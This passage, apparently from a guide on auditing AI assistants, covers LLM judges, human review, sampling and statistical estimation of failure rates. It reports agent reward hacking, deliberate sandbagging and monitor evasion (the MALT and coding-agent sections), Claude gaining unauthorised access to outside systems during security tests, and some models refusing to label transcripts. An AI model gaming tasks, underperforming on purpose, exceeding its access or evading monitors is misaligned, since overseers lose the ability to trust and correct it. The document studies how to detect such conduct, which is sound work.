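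The true rate of omissions was probably lower, because the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which a model disagreed with the original label, and they had changed the labelling rules since the original annotation. The "adult" label, for example, came to include professional and financial responsibilities, so an annotator who had left it off a sentence about a mortgage may not have overlooked anything. The models also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mother. Their suggestions were useful for finding sentences to recheck, as long as a person made the decision.

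### Changing what reviewers see, and when

Gao and colleagues tried to get this benefit without anchoring by having annotators label first and then showing them the model's output. Meta also starts with a blind review. Duolingo didn't compare this order with the alternative, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did, with 19 veterinary radiologists. The radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

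Radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgement first. Judging first took no extra time. It made no significant difference to accuracy (90% against 91%), partly because the AI was right more often than the radiologists, so those who followed it less also rejected some correct verdicts.

Those who judged first hardly used the AI, revising only 70 of 10,560 decisions, 65 of them to agree with it. This is a poor result for a clinic that wants help with diagnosis, but it suits an auditor who needs independent labels. The auditor can measure the AI judge against the first labels and use the revised ones to decide individual cases. Measuring against the revised labels would bring back the circularity, because people reconsider mostly where they and the AI judge disagree. Alternatively, a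 third person could settle each disagreement without knowing which verdict came from the software.

Auditors can also show reviewers the evidence but withhold the verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance. Raters recruited through Prolific checked whether sentences written by Gemini were factually correct. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence.

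When raters saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had got wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where it was right but lowered accuracy below the unaided level where it was wrong. When the team returned to the same pool of raters, who had become better at the task, the evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate. An auditor who adopts this method should therefore keep giving some items to unaided reviewers and compare the results.

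The form of an explanation may also matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people and an AI answered questions together, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. But whoever selects the evidence can steer the reviewer, a risk that also arises when investigators rely on AI summaries.

A debate gives the reviewer the case for both verdicts. For the dropped phone, one model would argue that "take care of it" promised a free repair, and another that it promised nothing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this format on people without relevant expertise, with 507 participants across all its experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between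 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single adviser argued for one side.

The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a correct belief about the topic and the rest with a false one. A final accuracy of 57.6% on a two-option question is still far too low for a reference label. Other results are mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one person's advice, but with AI debaters they were about equally accurate in both formats. Jain and colleagues found no gain from a single round of opposing AI arguments. Debate seems best suited to correcting a reviewer's prior belief, and none of these studies tested it for grading outputs against a policy.

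Finally, auditors can plant verdicts they know to be wrong and count how often reviewers overrule them. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions to measure how far radiologists deferred, but did not test whether planting them makes people more careful. The measurement is still useful, because a reviewer who confirms most of the planted errors is probably confirming most of the judge's real ones. Assessing one reviewer takes a fair number of planted verdicts. If a reviewer overrules 14 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Auditors also have to remove the planted verdicts before calculating the judge's accuracy, or they will be counted as the judge's own mistakes.

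## Which outputs should a person look at?

Reviewers can read only a small part of a busy assistant's output, and what an auditor can conclude depends on how that part was chosen. Suppose the electronics shop has 10,000 conversations, 800 of which break policy, and can pay for 400 reviews. As before, its LLM judge flags 640 of the violations and 552 acceptable conversations. The auditor could sample from the whole log, from only the flagged conversations, or from the flagged and unflagged conversations separately. The auditor could also run a second LLM judge and send people the conversations on which the two judges disagree. The table assumes that both judges are equally accurate and make errors independently.

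| How the auditor chooses 400 conversations | Violations reviewers should find | What the labels can show |
|---|---:|---|
| At random from the whole log | 32 | How common violations are |
| At random from the flags | 215 | How often a flag is right |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged, each at random | 111 | How common violations are, how often a flag is right, and roughly how many violations the judge misses |
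| At random from the judges' disagreements | 79 | What kinds of conversation the judges disagree about |

Random sampling from the whole log finds the fewest violations, but it is the only method that lets the auditor report the raw share (32 of 400, or 8%) as the log's violation rate. The result doesn't depend on how good the judge is. But 32 examples may not reveal much about the different ways the assistant fails, and if failures are rare, the sample may contain none.

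Reviewing flags finds the most violations per hour, which makes it the best choice for a team that wants examples to fix. Each confirmed flag is a real violation, so the auditor can also say that the log contains at least 215 violations, but not how many more there are.

Sending disagreements to a person works well if the judges make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would disagree about 256 of the 800 violations and both miss only 32. But if neither judge has the warranty terms, both will pass the promise to "take care of" a dropped phone, and no reviewer will see it. Agreement between the judges is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right.

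### Sampling some groups more heavily

Splitting the reviews between flagged and unflagged conversations is an example of stratified sampling. The auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, samples each one separately, and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. Suppose reviewers find violations in 107 of the 200 flagged conversations and 4 of the 200 unflagged ones:

estimated rate = (1,192 × 107/200 + 8,808 × 4/200) / 10,000 = (638 + 176) / 10,000 = 8.1%

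Without the weights, the auditor would report 111 out of 400, or 28%. The weights also make some labels matter much more than others, because each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 44 in the log, while each flagged one represents about 6. One mistaken label among the unflagged conversations moves the estimate by 0.44 percentage points, so it makes sense to have a second person check any violation found there.

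*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) uses stratified sampling to study what developers write about human oversight in instruction files for AI agents. The smallest category had 5,266 distinct passages and the largest about 247,000, so a simple random sample would have contained almost nothing from the rare categories. The researchers assigned each passage to the rarest category it matched, sampled roughly equal numbers from each category, and then reweighted the results.

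Sampling equal numbers of outputs from each group is a good choice when the auditor wants to know about every group. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked an LLM judge on 135 items for each type of score, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's score levels. A proportional sample might have come mostly from a model that produced many borderline answers. The experts' sheets showed neither the model's name nor the judge's label.

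When only the overall result matters, an auditor can save money by reviewing fewer items where the judge predicts human ratings well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most when the judge predicts ratings much better in some groups than in others, and when the groups it predicts well contain most of the items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) forms groups from the judge's confidence scores, because a single sensitivity and false-positive rate for all items can hide large differences between easy and hard cases. With either approach, some reviews are still worth keeping in every group, because a judge can be confidently wrong about a whole class of outputs.

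### When failures are rare

Suppose a log has a million transcripts, and 0.1% of them are bad. The judge is better than the shop's, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate:

real failures flagged = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
false alarms = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950
total flags = 50,850

Fewer than 2% of the flags mark real failures. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags takes about 4,240 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. The other 100 failures are not flagged, so reviewers never see them.

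There are so many false alarms because acceptable transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. The same judge would be far more useful if failures were more common:

| Share of a million transcripts that are bad | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 72,000 | 46,000 | 61% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

The middle row is close to what *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found for severe overselling and monitor evasion in the coding-agent sessions described earlier.

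An auditor can make the judge flag less readily, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. A judge with those error rates would flag 10,770 of the million transcripts. Reviewing them would take about 900 hours instead of 4,240, but the judge would miss 220 failures instead of 100.

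Anthropic's system also gives each conversation a priority score so that reviewers can start with the most serious cases. It caught 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rated high priority. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. The stronger classifier is an incomplete reference, since Anthropic says self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

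### Testing judges on agent transcripts

Auditors need human-labelled transcripts to measure how much misbehaviour a judge catches. In October 2025 METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models attempted 403 software and research tasks. It focuses on reward hacking, where an agent exploits a task or its scoring in an unintended way, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms.

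METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR presumed the other 8,229 were harmless but estimated that 6% of those labels, about 490, were wrong. A perfect judge would flag all the mislabelled transcripts and appear to have a 6% false-positive rate. METR therefore tested its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

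At a 5% false-positive rate, the best judges caught between 80% and 90% of the cases. In the setting METR uses for its own evaluations, they caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR chose 5% because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation, so the time available for review determined how many failures the judge would miss.

The 87% is rough because METR had only 103 examples of reward hacking, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The examples may also be easier to catch than real cases. METR produced about 90% of the transcripts with a behaviour of interest by instructing models to misbehave, and it says the results were often obvious. The judges still missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR's researchers had found by other methods, including keyword searches and looking for suspicious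 scores.

An auditor also cannot use MALT to predict what share of flags will be real, because 62% of the reviewed transcripts contain a behaviour of interest. At that rate, 97% of the flags from a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would be correct, compared with 1.8% in the log of a million. METR warns that the frequencies in its dataset are not meaningful estimates of how often agents misbehave.

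A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. The prompt stayed close to METR's so the results would be comparable. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

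Newer models therefore seem to have improved detection of reward hacking much more than detection of sandbagging. METR suspects that some sandbagging can't be recognised from a single transcript, which may be part of the reason. A deliberately poor attempt can look exactly like an honest failure, to a human reviewer as well as to a model.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, because trying to catch more cases produces more false alarms. They consider the same tools extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can still be useful when the AI auditor misses cases, provided whoever runs the audit knows roughly how many it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

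This is right for fairly common failures, but rare ones are hard to count as well as to catch. The judge flags 5.085% of the million transcripts. An auditor who knows its exact error rates can correct this to the true rate of 0.1%. But an auditor who thinks the false-positive rate is 4.9% instead of 5% will get 0.22%, more than double the true rate, and one who thinks it is 5.1% will get a negative number. If 8% of the transcripts were bad, the same mistakes would give estimates of 8.1% and 7.9%. When failures are much rarer than false alarms, people therefore have to review at least a sample of the flags before the auditor can report a rate.

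### Escalation with a guarantee

Another way to save reviewers' time is to let a judge model decide the cases it is confident about and send people the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the confidence threshold so that the judge's verdicts agree with people's at a guaranteed rate. In the paper's tests, judges picked the better of two answers, and people labelled a few hundred pairs, usually 500, to calibrate the threshold.

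Suppose the auditor wants the judge to disagree with people on no more than 10% of the cases it decides. Calibration then goes as follows:

1. Set a very strict threshold, such as a confidence of 0.999, and take the calibration items above it.
2. Count how often the judge disagrees with people on these items, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
3. If the limit is below 10%, lower the threshold and repeat. When the limit goes above 10%, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

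The upper limit allows for a lucky sample. If the judge disagrees with people on *k* of *n* items, the limit is the highest true rate *R* that satisfies:

P(*k* or fewer disagreements in *n* items, given *R*) ≥ δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the promise fails, which Jung and colleagues set at 10%. For example, if 200 items are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%), the limit is about 8.8% and the threshold passes. If a lower threshold admits 250 items with 20 disagreements (8%), the limit is about 10.7%, so the auditor has to stop even though the observed rate is below 10%.

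Without this allowance, the promise is unreliable. Jung and colleagues repeated their test on summaries 1,000 times with different random calibration sets, aiming for 90% agreement. Their method reached the target in 90.8% of runs. When they used GPT-4 alone and chose the lowest threshold with observed disagreement under 10%, they reached the target in only 47.5% of runs.

The method also needs a good measure of confidence, but model judges tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues gave the judge a few past choices by each of five people and had it predict what each would choose next. The more these predictions agreed, the higher the confidence. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement with people.

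To reduce costs, one study started with a cheap model, passed uncertain cases to stronger ones, and left a case undecided if the strongest was still unsure. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the models decided 63% of the cases, which would leave 37% for people to judge. When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

People also agreed less often on the undecided cases. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer, compared with 90.2% on the cases that the models decided. Escalation therefore sends reviewers the cases where a single human label is less reliable, so an auditor may need several reviewers and adjudication for each one.

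The guarantee covers only the average rate of agreement with the human majority, and only for cases the judge decides. It doesn't show that the majority is right, or that the judge is equally reliable for every group of customers.

A limit on the overall error rate can also be almost worthless if failures are uncommon. A program that passes all of the shop's conversations without reading them is wrong only 8% of the time, so it would meet a 10% limit while missing every violation. This problem doesn't arise when the judge chooses between two answers, because neither is the usual winner. An auditor looking for failures should set a separate error limit for the conversations that the judge passes, and it should be far below the expected failure rate.

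In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) use separate thresholds for rejecting and accepting attempts. Their judge scores how likely it is that an agent completed its task. The software rejects attempts with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and leaves the rest to a person. When at most 10% of automatic rejections were allowed to be wrong, their trained judge could take over about 30% of the attempts at tool-use tasks and 59% at web tasks. They focus on rejection because they could obtain useful guarantees for it, but this is less helpful to an auditor who mainly wants to know which outputs people can safely leave unread.

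Gan and colleagues also found that such guarantees can fail because the usual calculation assumes that calibration items are independent. Agent evaluations often contain many attempts at the same task, which tend to succeed or fail together. In one web dataset, 512 attempts at 32 tasks carried about as much information as 39 independent attempts. With the error limit set at 20%, the standard method let the judge decide 98% of the attempts. When the researchers drew new samples of tasks from the dataset, the judge's error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples, more than the 5% the guarantee allowed.

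Their solution is to resample whole tasks when calculating the upper limit. This is an approximation, but it passed all their tests on new tasks. They couldn't make the standard method fail in simulations, so the evidence against it comes from real data with strong clustering. An auditor can check for this problem by counting tasks or customers as well as transcripts.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when they differ by calibrating on answers from some models and judging answers from others. The method still met its targets at least 90% of the time, but with a 90% agreement target it decided only 32% of the cases. Other changes can be more damaging, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) notes recent findings that such guarantees fail when the data changes, unless someone verifies them again.

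A later method, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), gives uncertain cases a second automated evaluation before leaving them undecided. Its error rate stayed within the target in every configuration tested. Audits often involve graded scores, subjective judgements and judges whose internal probabilities aren't available, all of which the paper leaves to future work.

### Reading what the judge didn't flag

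However good the escalation rule is, auditors also need a sample of the outputs it would leave unread. They often hope to find no failures in it, and a result of zero does put a limit on the failure rate. If a share *p* of the items are failures, the chance that 300 random items contain none is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If about 1% of a system's outputs are failures, the chance of finding none in 300 random items is 5%. An auditor who finds no failures in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of items, so an auditor needs about 3,000 items without a failure to lower it to 0.1%.

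At the shop, about one in 55 unflagged conversations is a violation, so reviewing 300 of them should turn up about five violations, enough to reveal a problem.

The same 300 reviews would show little about the million transcripts. The judge left 949,150 unflagged, and a 1% limit allows for about 9,400 missed failures among them. Reviewers found 900 failures among the flagged transcripts, so the judge might be catching 90% of all failures or only 9%. To show that it catches at least half, reviewers would need to read about 3,160 unflagged transcripts and find no failures. That would take about 260 hours, on top of the 4,240 they spend on flags.

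These limits hold only if reviewers recognise every failure they read and the items are independent. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 items puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. In another of Gan and colleagues' datasets, 520 transcripts came from 13 tasks and gave about as much information as 30 independent transcripts. Finding no failures in them would only rule out rates above roughly 10%.

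A sample also can't reveal anything about outputs that are missing from the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the AI agents used to find those transcripts had missed a set in which Claude also had access. That set included a fourth incident, which the company found only later, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

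Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Random sampling would almost certainly have missed incidents this rare. The fourth incident was also missing from the original 141,000 transcripts, so people could not have found it even by reading all of them. Before choosing a sample, an auditor should compare the log with an independent record, such as a list of every test run, to check that nothing is missing.

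## How many human labels does an audit need, and what do they cost?

The electronics shop's judge flags 11.9% of the 10,000 conversations, although only 8% break policy. An auditor can correct the figure using the judge's error rates, but has to estimate those rates from human labels. If the sample of labels is small, the corrected figure can be less reliable than a simple count by reviewers.

### Correcting the judge's rate

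The raw rate combines the violations that the judge catches with its false alarms. Rearranging the earlier formula for it gives:

true rate = (raw rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)
= (0.1192 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.0592 / 0.74 = 0.08

Subtracting 0.06 removes the flags that the judge would raise even in a log with no violations. Dividing by 0.74 is needed because each extra percentage point of real violations raises the raw rate by only 0.74 points. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

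The two error rates have to come from human labels. Suppose reviewers label a separate random sample of 400 conversations and find 32 violations and 368 acceptable conversations, as they should on average. The estimate of sensitivity then depends on only 32 conversations. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, with one term for the judge's raw rate, one for the false-positive rate and one for sensitivity:

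variance = [0.1192 × 0.8808 / 10,000 + 0.92² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 368 + 0.08² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 32] / 0.74²
= (0.0000105 + 0.0001297 + 0.0000320) / 0.5476 = 0.000314

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, which is 1.77 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 11.5%. If the auditor ignored the judge and counted the violations among the 400 reviewed conversations, the standard error would be:

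√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 1.36 points

So the corrected rate is less precise than the simple count. It is about as precise as a count from 230 reviewed conversations, even though people reviewed 400 and the judge labelled 10,000. Dividing by 0.74 magnifies every error by about a third. The correction also uses only the judge's error rates from the reviewed sample, not the number of violations reviewers found there.

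Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats a simple count, assuming that the judge can read an unlimited number of outputs. To meet their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on violations and acceptable outputs must be right about 85% of the time when half the outputs are violations, and about 94% of the time when 8% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

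Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found similar results with newer models. They had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, making 56 model-checker pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels than a simple count, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Even these results relied on the generous assumptions that the checker cost nothing to run and that people could label correct and incorrect answers in the ideal proportion without first finding out which were which.

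A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how many human labels it saved. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but an auditor using it would have needed four times as many human labels as one using a simple count. GPT-5.5 gets most questions right, so a judge can be accurate just by accepting nearly all its answers. When GPT-5.5 checked the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 89% of the time and reduced the labels needed by about 30%.

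The correction is still useful when the labels come from a different set of outputs. Suppose the shop applies its 400 labels to the next month's log, in which 12% of conversations break policy. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the judge will flag 14.9% of conversations, and the correction will return 12%. Subtracting last month's gap of 3.9 points would give 11%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this correction stays accurate when the violation rate differs between the two sets, while several alternatives don't.

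But the judge's error rates may change too, especially from one assistant to another. Suppose a second assistant writes longer replies and the judge wrongly flags 8% of its acceptable conversations instead of 6%. If its true violation rate is also 8%, the old error rates will give a corrected rate of 10.5%, and the second assistant will look worse than the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore asks evaluators to justify using one set of calibration labels for several models. It also recommends reporting whether a published figure is raw or corrected, the judge's estimated error rates, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.

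### Prediction-powered inference

If reviewers label a random sample from the log under audit, the auditor can make better use of their labels. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over the whole log and adds the average gap between human and judge on the reviewed sample:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on reviewed items

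Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose reviewers read 400 random conversations and find 35 violations, and the judge flagged 55 of the same 400, including 29 of those 35. The average gap between the human and judge labels is (35 − 55) / 400, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate is 11.92% − 5% ≈ 6.9%.

The sample above happened to contain unusually many flagged conversations (13.75%, against 11.92% in the log). This version of the method responds by lowering the estimate by the whole difference, from the reviewers' 8.75% to 6.9%. That is too much, because many of the extra flags are false alarms. The auditor can instead give the judge a weight:

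estimate = reviewers' average + weight × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on reviewed items)

The best weight for this judge is about 0.52, which gives 8.75% + 0.52 × (11.92% − 13.75%) = 7.8%.

The following table compares the methods, treating the log as a random sample of the assistant's behaviour.

| Method, with 400 reviews | Standard error (points) | Reviews needed for the same precision without a judge |
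|---|---:|---:|
| Rate correction | 1.77 | 230 |
| Human labels alone | 1.36 | 400 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 1.32 | 420 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 0.52 | 1.08 | 630 |

The plain version, with a weight of 1, gains almost nothing because it counts each flag as a whole violation. About 54% of flagged conversations break policy, compared with 2% of the others, so a flag raises the chance of a violation by only 52 percentage points. The best weight equals that difference, 0.52. The variance falls as the weight rises from 0 to 0.52, then rises at the same pace, and the benefit disappears at 1.04, just above the plain version's weight of 1.

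With the best weight, the gain depends on *r*, the correlation between the human labels and the judge's labels. The variance is that of human labels alone multiplied by:

1 − *r*² × (share of items not reviewed)

For the shop's judge, *r*² is 0.384. With 96% of the log unreviewed, the factor is 1 − 0.384 × 0.96 = 0.63, and 400 / 0.63 is about 630.

With a yes-or-no judge, the weighted method comes to the same thing as splitting the sample into flagged and unflagged conversations and weighting the two groups by their true sizes. In the sample above, reviewers confirmed 29 of 55 flags and found 6 violations among 345 unflagged conversations:

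(1,192 × 29/55 + 8,808 × 6/345) / 10,000 = 7.8%

This may be easier to explain to the reader of an audit than a tuned weight.

In theory, the weighted method is never less precise than human labels alone, since the weight can fall to zero if the judge is useless. But the auditor has to estimate the weight from the same reviews, and estimating it from only a few dozen labels can add a lot of error.

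### The factor-of-two limit

In the shop's case, 400 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 630 human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this gain. The limit applies when people label a random sample, the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the audited system's outputs, and both are right at least 50% of the time. Under these conditions, no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs the judge evaluates.

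The reason is easiest to see with a judge that gives each output a probability *p* of being acceptable, where these probabilities are accurate on average:

1. Let *b* be the share of outputs that are acceptable. Before anyone consults the judge, the variance of a human label is *b*(1 − *b*), which is less than the failure rate, 1 − *b*.
2. Once the judge has given its probability, the remaining variance is *p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the outputs.
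3. If the judge had to choose a label at random using its own probabilities, it would be wrong with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The remaining variance is therefore half the judge's error rate.
4. If the judge errs at least as often as the system fails, the remaining variance is at least (1 − *b*)/2. This is more than half of the variance in step 1.

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the judge can't reduce that number by more than half. Dorner and colleagues prove this limit separately for yes-or-no judges.

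The shop narrowly fails to meet the condition, because its judge is wrong about 712 conversations and 800 break policy. A more general version of the theorem divides 2 by the ratio of these numbers, giving a limit of 2 / (712 / 800) = 2.25. Even if the judge read an unlimited number of conversations, its *r*² of 0.384 would make each label worth only 1 / (1 − 0.384) = 1.62.

The condition is much harder to avoid when failures are rare. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, the judge makes about 50 errors for every real failure, and its *r*² is 0.015. Combining its verdicts with a random sample of human labels would improve the estimate only as much as collecting about 1.5% more labels.

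In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, stayed below a factor of two, and often far below it, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also show that a judge can have any level of agreement with people and still save no labels, such as a program that passes every conversation without reading it.

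There are two main ways around the limit. One applies when the task is easier to judge than to do, because the judge can then make far fewer errors than the system. If the shop gave its judge better access to warranty and payment records, and sensitivity rose to 95% while the false-positive rate fell to 1%, *r*² would rise to 0.83 and each human label would be worth up to six. To match the precision of 400 human labels, reviewers would need to read about 70 conversations instead of 250. Improving the judge may therefore save more reviews than a better statistical method. But 70 random conversations would contain only five or six violations, far too few to confirm that the judge's sensitivity is 95%.

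The other way is to review a larger share of the flagged conversations than a random sample would. With the original judge and 400 reviews, the estimate is most precise when about 134 reviews go to flagged conversations and 266 to the others. A random sample would include only about 48 flagged conversations. The standard error falls to 0.90 points, which would take about 900 random labels to match without a judge. Unflagged conversations still get more of the reviews because there are seven times as many of them.

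### Planning the number of reviews

An auditor can also start from the precision required and work backwards. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats this as a two-stage design, in which the judge scores all *N* items and people score a random subset. First, the auditor works out *n**, the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge. The number of reviews needed with one is then:

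reviews = *N*(1 − *r*²) / (*N*/*n** − *r*²)

For the shop's log and judge, this gives:

| Desired 95% margin of error | Random human labels alone | Reviews with the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| ±3 points | 310 | 200 |
| ±2 points | 710 | 450 |
| ±1 point | 2,830 | 1,950 |

Whether 200 reviews are enough depends on the decision. If the shop will withdraw its assistant when more than 15% of conversations break policy, an estimate of 8% with a margin of 3 points is precise enough to decide. If the limit is 9%, even 1,950 reviews may be too few.

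Having the judge label more conversations soon helps very little. To match 400 human labels, people must review about 250 conversations if the judge labels 10,000, and about 248 if it labels 20,000. However many the judge labels, people must review at least *n*(1 − *r*²), which is 246.

The formula needs a value for *r*² before the audit begins, usually from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates *r*², the auditor will plan too few reviews. For example, if the pilot puts *r*² at 0.6 when it is really 0.384, the auditor will plan 164 reviews, expecting them to be worth 400 labels, but they will be worth about 260. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying several plausible ones.

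The paper also calculates how much an auditor saves by reviewing fewer items where the judge predicts human ratings well. In one example with two groups of 500 items, *r*² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human labels, people need to review only 94 items, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. With a poor split, they need to review 195, 150 from the first and 45 from the second. Avoiding a bad split matters more than finding the ideal one. Compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, the ideal split saved at most about 13% of reviews in the paper's examples, and barely 2% when the values of *r*² were 0.6 and 0.3.

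An auditor can form such groups without a judge, from the audited model's stated confidence. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. With 200 labels divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, against about 2.8 for a simple random sample. With equal numbers from each group, the error was 4.56 points, because too many labels went to confidence levels that the model rarely used. The model's confidence was poorly calibrated, but this didn't bias the result, since the auditor used the confidence only to group the answers.

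### Stopping early

All these plans fix the number of reviews in advance. Auditors may prefer to check the results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear, but an ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for repeated checks. If an auditor computes one at five evenly spaced points, there is about a 14% chance that at least one misses the true rate. An auditor who stops as soon as an interval supports the result they wanted may well publish one that misses.

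*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the auditor check the results after every label. It produces a series of intervals, and the chance that all of them contain the true rate is 95%, or whatever level the auditor sets. The method first selects items for human review at a constant rate. Once people have labelled at least 30, it estimates how uncertain the human label is for each new item and is more likely to select those with high uncertainty. Every item keeps some chance of review, and each human label is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance, so a label on an item with a 5% chance counts 20 times.

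On data from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method that also allowed continuous monitoring needed about 1,100. An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance needs at most about 385 random labels for an ordinary 95% interval of that width, even without a judge. Being able to stop at any time therefore took more than twice as many labels. It makes most sense when the failure rate is likely to be far from the limit that matters, because a wide interval can then settle the question early.

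When an audit has very few human labels, its estimates of the judge's error rates can be badly wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate. In the sample of 400 described above, the judge caught 29 of 35 violations and wrongly flagged 26 of 365 acceptable conversations. The method would restrict sensitivity to between about 74% and 88% and the false-positive rate to between about 6% and 9%. It then finds the failure rate and error rates that best fit all the human and judge labels together, keeping the error rates within those ranges.

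These are 75% ranges, so the true error rate will fairly often lie outside them, which biases the result. The researchers accept some bias in return for less random error. In their tests, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that didn't divide the items into groups. A version with separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. An auditor who has to defend the result to a sceptical reader may still prefer an unbiased method with a wider interval.

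### The cheapest mix of people and software

Since judge calls cost money too, the cheapest audit isn't always the one with the fewest human labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of items that people should review to get the most precise estimate from a given budget. When the auditor gives the judge the best weight, their formula becomes:

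best share = √[ (1 − *r*²)/*r*² × (cost of a judgement / cost of a review) ]

Suppose a judgement costs 2 cents and a human review costs $5. These prices are only illustrative. With an *r*² of 0.384:

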